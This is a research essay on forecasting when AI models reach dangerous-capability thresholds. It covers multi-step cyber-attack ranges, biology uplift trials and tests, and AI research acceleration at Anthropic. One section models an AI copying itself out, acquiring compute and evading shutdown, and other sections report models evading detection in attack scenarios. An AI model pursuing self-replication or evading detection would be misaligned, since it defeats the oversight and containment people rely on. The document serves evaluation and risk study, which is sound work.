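The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because it depends partly on how finely the designers divide the attack. If they split every step into two equally hard steps, *n* doubles, *p* rises to its square root and P stays the same. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this by measuring a task's length in the time a human needs to do it. If a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work, it doesn't matter whether a 60-minute task consists of one step or six, and doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. This works only if a minute of one task is as hard for the model as a minute of another, which Ord recognised might be untrue.

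Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a way to score the difficulty of an attack with unequal steps. Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers. Its experts give each step a score *s*, usually between 0 and 10, for how hard it would be for a human, and then combine the scores as

difficulty = ln(Σ exp(s_i) − (n − 1)) + orchestration/5

where orchestration is a separate score for the planning that holds the steps together. Because of the exponentials, the hardest steps dominate. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step imitation of a documented espionage operation, the two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0 and together account for about half of the sum inside the logarithm. The formula resembles the chain model. If a step's failure rate grows in proportion to exp(s), then the sum of exponentials is proportional to −ln P, as long as the failure rates are small. But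 nobody has yet shown that scores based on human difficulty predict where models fail.

### Single tasks and whole scenarios

Forecasting would be easier if developers could predict success on whole attacks from scores on single tasks, which are easy to collect. RAND, an American research organisation, found a sharp rise in what models could do on single tasks. In an earlier experiment, people who had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a tool that lets a model work on a computer by itself, solved every one of these challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.6 completed only half of "The Last Ones" on average.

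Success rates on single tasks also fail to predict how often a model finishes the whole range. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level single tasks. If each of the range's 32 steps had been as hard as one of those tasks and the model had no retries, it would have finished about once in 24,000 runs instead of three times in ten. Most of the steps must be much easier than an expert-level task, or the model must have recovered from many failures.

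Irregular tested the same models on single tasks and on scenarios made up of long operations. The single tasks cover three areas, and the scenarios require the model to plan, adapt and recover from setbacks. The table gives average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
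| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The scenario score more than doubled, while the single-task scores rose by at most 15 points. Such a difference can arise because a chain's success rate is the product of the success rates of its steps. If every step is equally likely to succeed, raising the chain's success rate from 27% to 59% means cutting the failure rate per step by roughly 60%, whatever the chain's length. In a chain of ten steps, the success rate per step would have to rise from 88% to 95%.

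It is harder to say which steps improved. Evasion was the weakest area for both models and hardly changed. If every scenario had needed one evasion step of that difficulty, with no retries, Astra could not have scored much above 52%. So evasion was probably not a bottleneck in most scenarios, or the models found ways around it. The two areas that improved were close to their ceilings, and their scores are not very precise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had reported scores of 98%, 91% and 56% for Sol on the single tasks, four to six points higher than the later comparison. That difference between two reports on the same model is as large as some of the gains a forecaster would want to extrapolate.

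Part of the improvement may have come from abilities that single tasks don't measure. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft on the scenario suite, reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they must put them in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. Irregular also observed that Sol performed worse on tasks that required it to stay coherent for a long time. If that ability limits success, multiplying single-task scores leaves out the most important factor. Irregular's results support the first premise, in that a whole attack requires more than the abilities needed for its separate steps, but they don't show whether the additional ability is one general skill or several.

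### A steep curve and an unknown one

Because P changes so quickly with *p*, small errors in *p* become large errors in the forecast success rate on a given date. As with single test items, this does not magnify errors in forecasting the date when P will reach a given level.

Let θ again be a model's ability, and let f be the link curve, which turns ability into the chance of success at a particular task, so that P = f(θ). If f always rises, P reaches a level L when θ reaches f⁻¹(L). A forecaster who knew f would therefore only need to forecast when ability will reach a known value. A small error *e* in ability changes P by f′(θ) × e, and P rises at a rate of f′(θ) × dθ/dt. Dividing the first by the second gives the error in the date, e/(dθ/dt), which does not depend on the steepness of the curve.

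Suppose the failure rate per step, measured as −ln p, is now 0.1 and halves every six months. The chance of completing 32 steps after *t* months is

P = exp(−32 × 0.1 × 2^(−t/6))

This gives 4% today, 20% after six months, 45% after a year and 67% after 18 months, with P passing 50% just after month 13. If progress runs three months late, the month-12 forecast is too high by one point for a single step (97.5% instead of 96.5%) and by 13 points for the chain (45% instead of 32%). But the delay is the same for both, since the chain passes 50% exactly three months late and the single step reaches any given level three months late.

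In this example, doubling the number of steps delays the whole curve by six months without changing its shape, so a longer chain does not make the rise more sudden. P takes just under 13 months to go from 5% to 50% whether the chain has eight steps or 32. This depends on the failure rate halving steadily. If a bottleneck were removed all at once, P would rise faster.

A forecaster who doesn't know the curve can get the date wrong even with a perfect forecast of *p*. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether the attack has the equivalent of eight hard steps or 32. The chance of success could then pass 50% in either month 2 or month 14. If the estimate of total difficulty is wrong by a factor of *k*, the date is wrong by log₂ k halving times. A small mistake therefore moves the date only a little, but a tenfold mistake moves it by more than three halving times.

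Researchers disagree about the curve by factors of that size even for METR's tasks, which have tens of thousands of runs. Ord's constant failure rate fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own formula. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton found that a declining failure rate fitted better. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the results equally well, but they differ twentyfold on the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time. METR first estimated that the length of task models can complete half the time doubled about every seven months. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% measure, for models since late 2024. At those rates, the twentyfold difference between the curves, which is 4.3 doublings, moves the date of 99% reliability by 18 to 30 months.

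Zhao shows that when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a single curve of success against length can fit a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises as a task goes on. Collecting more results of the same kind would not settle which is true. Repeating the same tasks helps, because it shows how often two runs of a task both succeed. Applied to METR's data, this method gave no evidence of a falling failure rate, and it gave some evidence against one for five leading models in one release. Those results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and Zhao concludes that researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

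"Cooling Tower" shows how large the error can be when a forecaster uses the curve from one attack to predict another. An estimate based on its number of steps and the results on "The Last Ones" understated its total difficulty by a factor of about 11. The later checkpoint's failure rate would have had to halve 3.4 more times before the model finished "Cooling Tower" 89% of the time. At one halving every six months, that is a delay of about 20 months. The delay would be much shorter at the pace of early 2026, when the failure rate per step on "The Last Ones" fell by more than half between two checkpoints of the same model.

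## Biological weapons and the subskills that written tests miss

A cyber range lets researchers run an attack from start to finish and measure how far a model gets. They can't do this for a biological weapon, because completing the task would mean making one. Published safety policies divide the threat into broad parts, roughly planning, acquisition, laboratory work and delivery. Evaluators test some pieces of these parts, mostly with written questions and sometimes with harmless stand-ins in a laboratory, and leave other pieces out. An unmeasured subskill is an ability that the whole task needs but no test covers, so a forecaster who knew every test result would still know nothing about it.

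Suppose a novice's chance of success is P = K × H, where K is the chance of getting correct instructions from a model and H is the chance of then carrying them out successfully. Written tests give information only about K. If better models raise K from 50% to 95%, P rises from 2.5% to 4.8% when H is 5%, and from 30% to 57% when H is 60%. The test results are the same in both cases. Once K reaches 100%, P equals H, which the tests don't measure. H may be rising too, since a better model can explain a technique more clearly or spot a mistake in a photograph, but a written score doesn't show how fast.

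### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version with 322 questions, which virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question sets out a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

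Models passed that mark early. The table combines scores from TakeOverBench's tracking page for the test, *Biological weapons development*, with 2026 results from OpenAI and from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
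| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% (OpenAI), 57.8% (SecureBio) |

The scores are not strictly comparable. SecureBio's figure for Astra excludes questions the model refused to answer, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for the 107 of the full test's 279 questions that don't need images.

Even so, the scores behave much like the benchmark averages discussed earlier. A straight line through the scores of o3 and Opus 4.5 would have predicted about 53% for September 2026, three to five points below the actual result. Two scores are a weak basis for a trend, but the forecast would have been good enough for most purposes. It would have been very little help in forecasting the capability threshold. The first model in the table already scored above OpenAI's expert mark when it came out, before SecureBio had published the test, and every later model has scored further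 above it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

People can also use models to answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while novices who also had AI models scored 27.7%, more than the virologists' average. Across all the study's tests, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is strong evidence of uplift on written tasks. Because laboratory work involves more than answering questions, it is not strong evidence that a model had crossed OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns meaningful help to novices.

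### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through.

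Participants worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping cells alive in culture, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

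Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had assumed much higher rates when deciding how many people to recruit. A companion survey had asked subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, what would happen.

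| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Survey forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The survey forecast was clearly wrong about how many people with AI would succeed. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 should have finished, but only four did, which is far too few to explain by chance. For the group without AI, the forecast implied about nine successes, and chance would produce five or fewer about one time in ten. But the forecast ratio of 2.3 between the two groups' success rates lies just inside the trial's confidence interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This holds if a large effect means 15 extra successes per hundred people, but the trial could easily have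 missed a doubling of a low success rate. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

The secondary outcomes were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, versus 55.3% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but reached it among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also finished this task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose that analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome.

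AI helped most with cell culture, but that help did not carry over to completing all three core tasks. About 53 people in the AI group and 42 in the other group succeeded at cell culture. Of these, only four in the AI group and five in the other also completed the remaining two tasks. Most of the difficulty therefore lay outside cell culture, though the numbers are too small to conclude that AI made the later work harder.

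The trial also left out much of a real project. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, so participants did not have to acquire anything, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Planning an attack and delivering a weapon were outside the trial's scope. The 5% success rate on the core tasks therefore does not estimate the chance that a novice could make a weapon, and neither would a much higher rate.

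Other hands-on studies are smaller or harder to interpret. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make a common bacterium produce a test substance. One group had a reasoning model and the other had only the internet. Ten participants are too few to establish an effect. Such studies can take months to plan and run, according to the same report.

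AISI published more alarming results in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, and AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. A written test could also cover planning, but the second finding is about physical work. It does not contradict Active Site's result, because a few of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without any AI. The size of the uplift depends on how many more succeed with it.

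### The evaluations of late 2026

OpenAI regards learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. Tacit knowledge is what people usually learn by doing the work or watching someone else do it. To assess GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on red-teaming, outside testing, earlier laboratory studies and four sets of written questions. The table gives Astra's scores on the questions. The last column counts every refusal as correct, to set an upper bound on what the model knows.

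| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold. One of these, the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, is above it only because of how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. Its score would have been about 86% if it had done as well on those 16 as on the others, so OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on an assumption about answers the model never gave. OpenAI also warns that some apparent jumps in the scores come from safety training,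 since a model that refuses more questions gets a higher adjusted score. A forecast extrapolated from the last column would therefore reflect changes in caution as well as ability.

Astra's performance relative to experts also varies across the four tests. It scores well above the expert mark on questions about errors in unpublished protocols but below it on questions about errors in published ones. Part of the reason may be that different experts set the two marks. Still, the pattern suggests that one number may not represent all the subskills of laboratory work, even when the evaluator measures them all on paper.

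Based on this evidence, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish between models.

The Critical level for biology covers models that help experts create novel threats or that complete the whole engineering process by themselves. OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts experimental results, and Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all of them. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. The best score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for Astra, and the threshold is 0.60, so two more improvements of that size would reach it. In another protein test, the score went from 0.529 to 0.528 against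 a threshold of 0.600. Extrapolation would put the crossing a few months away on the first test and would give no date on the second. OpenAI calls its approach to the thresholds preliminary. For the three newest tests, it consulted 14 outside experts and wrote each time that setting a threshold was difficult.

By November 2026, OpenAI was trying to measure more of the process. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of a new test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out several weeks' worth of laboratory work in simulation. The model had to design an experiment with harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance after the start. This comes closer to the full sequence of laboratory tasks than any question-and-answer test. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and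 OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning.

The same system card reports that two leading experts in pandemic science tried, with minimal prompting, to get a version of the model without safeguards to suggest new threats. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This weakness matters for the Critical threshold but not for the High one, because a novice who wants to make a known agent does not need a creative model.

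SecureBio had found a similar mixture in GPT-5.6 Sol that summer. The model scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests and gave experts meaningful help with sensitive tasks, but it still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test built with SecureBio in which an agent tries to recreate a specialised biological AI tool from limited published information. According to OpenAI, a version of Astra without safeguards recovered 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. Those tasks need long sequences of actions, so models are improving at more than recall. But the tasks take place entirely on a computer and don't measure the physical work.

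### Does the gap protect anyone?

Some researchers think the main obstacle is hands-on skill, and that written scores overstate the hazard because they measure knowledge instead. The Los Alamos pilot is based on the premise that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. Active Site's trial gave this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows techniques that text describes badly. Participants with AI lost confidence in its usefulness as the weeks went on, and those who used it more did no better at cell culture. The uplift also differs greatly between written tests, which showed more than a threefold rise in accuracy, and hands-on trials, which showed no measurable rise in completed work.

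Other researchers think the trials understate the hazard. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so lack of experience is a weak defence. A trial measures success on the route its researchers chose, which may not be the easiest one available to an attacker. Active Site's results support the paper on one point. More than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

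The most useful evidence on this disagreement comes from the trial's chat records. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models had often given participants incorrect advice. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them. Similarly, Hong and colleagues had found that people with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in AISI's December 2025 tests, models exceeded AISI's expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

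So part of the apparent lack of manual skill was a lack of correct information. In the formula above, K was much lower for this work than the virology scores suggested, and a different written test could have shown this. This weakens the view that physical skill will hold novices back however much models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice on these points. Better advice may not be enough, since a novice can still contaminate a culture while following perfect instructions. But it removes one known cause of failure, so the trial probably underestimates what novices could do in the laboratory with current models.

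The models' age adds to the doubt. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session and ten months after the release of o3, one of the models in the trial. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst case for frontier models. They also note that participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and that 40% of those with access never gave a model an image to examine. A determined attacker would presumably learn faster or look for an experienced collaborator.

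The second view seems stronger for laboratory work, but the first is still reasonable for the whole task. These trials give no evidence that novices can easily acquire materials or deliver a weapon, and better advice on assembling DNA does not help with either.

### What a saturated test leaves undecided

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is a review of the field that focuses on this gap. Turner, who works on biosecurity and data science at the University of Virginia, asks what the evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. For a model's score to indicate that risk, it has to carry over to the answers a novice gets from the model, then to work at the bench, then to a complete project outside a supplied laboratory, and finally to a person who wants to cause harm. The last step depends on intent rather than capability.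 The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, but the absence of attacks could reflect a lack of ability, intent or opportunity.

When a written test saturates, a forecaster can reasonably infer that the knowledge it covers no longer limits what people can do with the best models. The forecaster can also predict that a cautious developer will take precautions, because models that outscore experts weaken its case that the ability is absent. In 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards five months after the release of o1, the first model in the table above the expert mark, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a High rating two months later. Both companies had other evidence, so this timing is only a rough guide, but written tests may predict when developers will take precautions much better than they predict when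 novices will be able to do the work.

Forecasting the second date requires a trend in hands-on success, and a single trial gives only one point. Another trial of the same design with 2026 models would add another. If four of 77 people finished in the first trial and ten of 77 in the second, the rise could still be due to chance, so the slope would be very uncertain. Larger trials would help, but they take longer to organise, so the models would be older when the results came out.

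Suppose a trial large enough to be conclusive confirmed the pooled estimate that AI multiplies the success rate for the complete set of core tasks by 1.42. The rate would rise from 6.6% with internet access alone, which is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, to 9.4% with AI. That is 28 more successes among 1,000 novices with a well-equipped laboratory. OpenAI's framework gives no way to tell whether that increase is "meaningful" assistance.

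## Autonomy thresholds that no single test decides

Thresholds for biology and cyber attack concern a particular task, so an evaluator can at least imagine a test that would settle whether a model has reached them. Autonomy thresholds concern broader outcomes, such as a company no longer needing its research staff, AI progress doubling in speed, or a model sustaining itself without human support. Tests can measure only some of the factors that determine these outcomes, which include the model's abilities, how much computing power a company has, how its staff spend their time, and how quickly someone notices a stray copy of the model.

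### Survival without human support

To keep running without human help, a model would need a copy of its own weights (the numbers that define it), computers to run them on, money to pay for the computers and a way to avoid being shut down. Nobody can safely release a model to find out whether it would succeed. AISI's benchmark RepliBench (2025) splits self-replication into families of component tasks, which evaluators can test one at a time.

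Component scores are better at ruling self-replication out than at showing that it would work. A model that always fails to pay for a server can't survive alone, unless a human accomplice pays. If it passes every component, the result still depends on what other people do. Suppose that each running copy starts *c* new copies a week and lasts *L* weeks before someone shuts it down. The average number of successors per copy is

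R = c × L

If R is below 1, the copies die out, and if it is above 1, their number can grow. A model that starts one copy every two weeks has an R of 0.5 if defenders take one week to find each copy, and 1.5 if they take three. A test might measure the copying rate, *c*, but how long each copy lasts, *L*, depends on cloud companies and security teams. The model could therefore cross the threshold without any change in its scores.

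Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 relies partly on this kind of argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes the company's case as a claim that it would detect and contain a model that copied itself out, but doubts that it could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. This disagreement is at least as much about the company's monitoring as about the model's ability.

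### From tests to surveys and trends

Research automation has a fuller public record. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reaches one if it can fully automate entry-level research work, and the other if it can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains in how efficiently developers use it.

Hard research tasks can rule out the first level only while models fail them. That period was nearly over by November 2025. A LessWrong post by Wunan reproduces a comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk on the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. Wijk wrote that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation. Heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, but noted that the card contained very little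 evidence against an imminent acceleration.

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 met the autonomy threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which was whether the model could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people initially chose something else. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question.

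METR found several faults in this survey. An answer of "below 50%" could mean a 1% chance or a 49% chance, which have very different implications for a developer deciding on safeguards. Anthropic had also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and the survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well. In its own trial in early 2025, covered in its *Progress Report* (2025), developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed that it had made them faster.

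METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgment on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR's most important criticism for forecasting was that Anthropic had looked for the wrong event. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously before a model could replace the staff. Survey respondents asked about replacement could therefore keep answering "no" during the acceleration the survey was supposed to warn about. METR suggested tracking earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research.

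Anthropic was already moving towards using trends in April 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's July policy then defined a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. The baseline must be the fastest extended pace that the company has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

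The risk report that followed in August covered models up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the best task-based tests were saturated and that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for this risk, but less confidently than before. Two remaining measures disagreed about an unreleased model called Model 2. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz counts as about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had specialised the model for internal work. If so, a forecaster using the index would have missed the improvement that mattered most for this threshold.

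*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though the pace had not yet doubled. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

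### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also investigated the acceleration directly, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

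The published estimates come from the capability index, and they vary with the method.

| Comparison with the earlier pace | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

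METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion is still the best available, because METR had far more access than any other outside group and was free to publish its overall judgement.

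In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Anthropic did not declare that it had met the threshold until later in November. So even in hindsight, people with good information could place the crossing before mid-July or in November, and a forecast can't be scored more precisely than that.

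### The case for an easier forecast

Research acceleration should be easier to forecast than the hazards in the structural argument. Its threshold includes a number, twice the baseline pace, and because acceleration is continuous, the pace must pass 1.2 and 1.5 times the baseline first. Analysts can estimate it from many benchmarks with many items, and the outcome does not depend on one lucky attempt by an attacker.

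The record partly supports this objection. Anyone who had seen the private estimate of just under 2 in August could have predicted a crossing within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports further estimates from Anthropic's system cards. These were at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, or 1.9 with recent internal models included. The estimates don't all measure the same quantity, but they all suggested that the threshold was close.

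Forecasts made further ahead were less accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and according to Mowshowitz the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. A 90% increase in pace is at least three times the increase Greenblatt expected, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Forecasts of this continuous quantity gave useful warning a few months ahead, which fits the objection, but little warning a year ahead.

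### A baseline that nobody can observe

Part of the difficulty is that this threshold concerns a rate of change. Suppose that an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, and that each model's score is typically 2 points off the trend. If an analyst compares two models released three months apart, the typical error in the yearly rate is √2 × 2/0.25, or about 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point acceleration. With models released a year apart, the error falls to under 3 points, but the result is an average over the whole year. If the pace rises steadily from one to three times the baseline during that year, the average is twice the baseline, and the pace reached that level six months before the analyst could report it.

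The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR used the average pace over a 19-month period, whereas Anthropic's policy calls for the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. If the fastest stretch was 20% above the average, METR's 1.9 becomes about 1.6. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. If the baseline ends before reasoning models, that change alone would produce a doubling, but if it includes them, the pace would have to double again. To choose between these baselines, an analyst has to know when AI's help became significant, which is part of what the measurement is supposed to determine.

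Whether progress has doubled also depends on the scale. A quantity that doubles every year grows at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale its yearly gain doubles. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so claims about how fast ability grows have no firm meaning. Anthropic's definition avoids part of this problem by expressing progress as effective scaling. But analysts must still infer effective scaling from benchmark scores, and Lewis's objection applies to that inference.

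An experiment could in principle supply the missing baseline by having people work without AI. METR (2026) tried this with software developers and found that the developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will do representative work without it.

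### From productivity to progress

Staff surveys measure researchers' productivity, but doubling productivity does not double the rate of progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a 9-fold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of gains in one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, efficiency must improve 27-fold, as much as it normally would in three years.

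Cotra estimates that tripling the pace of efficiency gains would take 4 to 9 times as much effective labour, or about 10 times as much after several months, once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Better methods come from experiments, which need computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power follows its earlier trend, the pace of gains grows with the square root of effective labour, so tripling it takes 3², or 9, times as much labour.

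The labour needed to triple the pace depends heavily on how strongly the pace responds to labour. If the pace grows with labour raised to the power α, tripling it requires 3^(1/α) times as much labour, which is about 5 times for an α of 0.7 and 39 times for an α of 0.3. A forecaster would therefore need a good estimate of α before using a productivity figure to predict the date.

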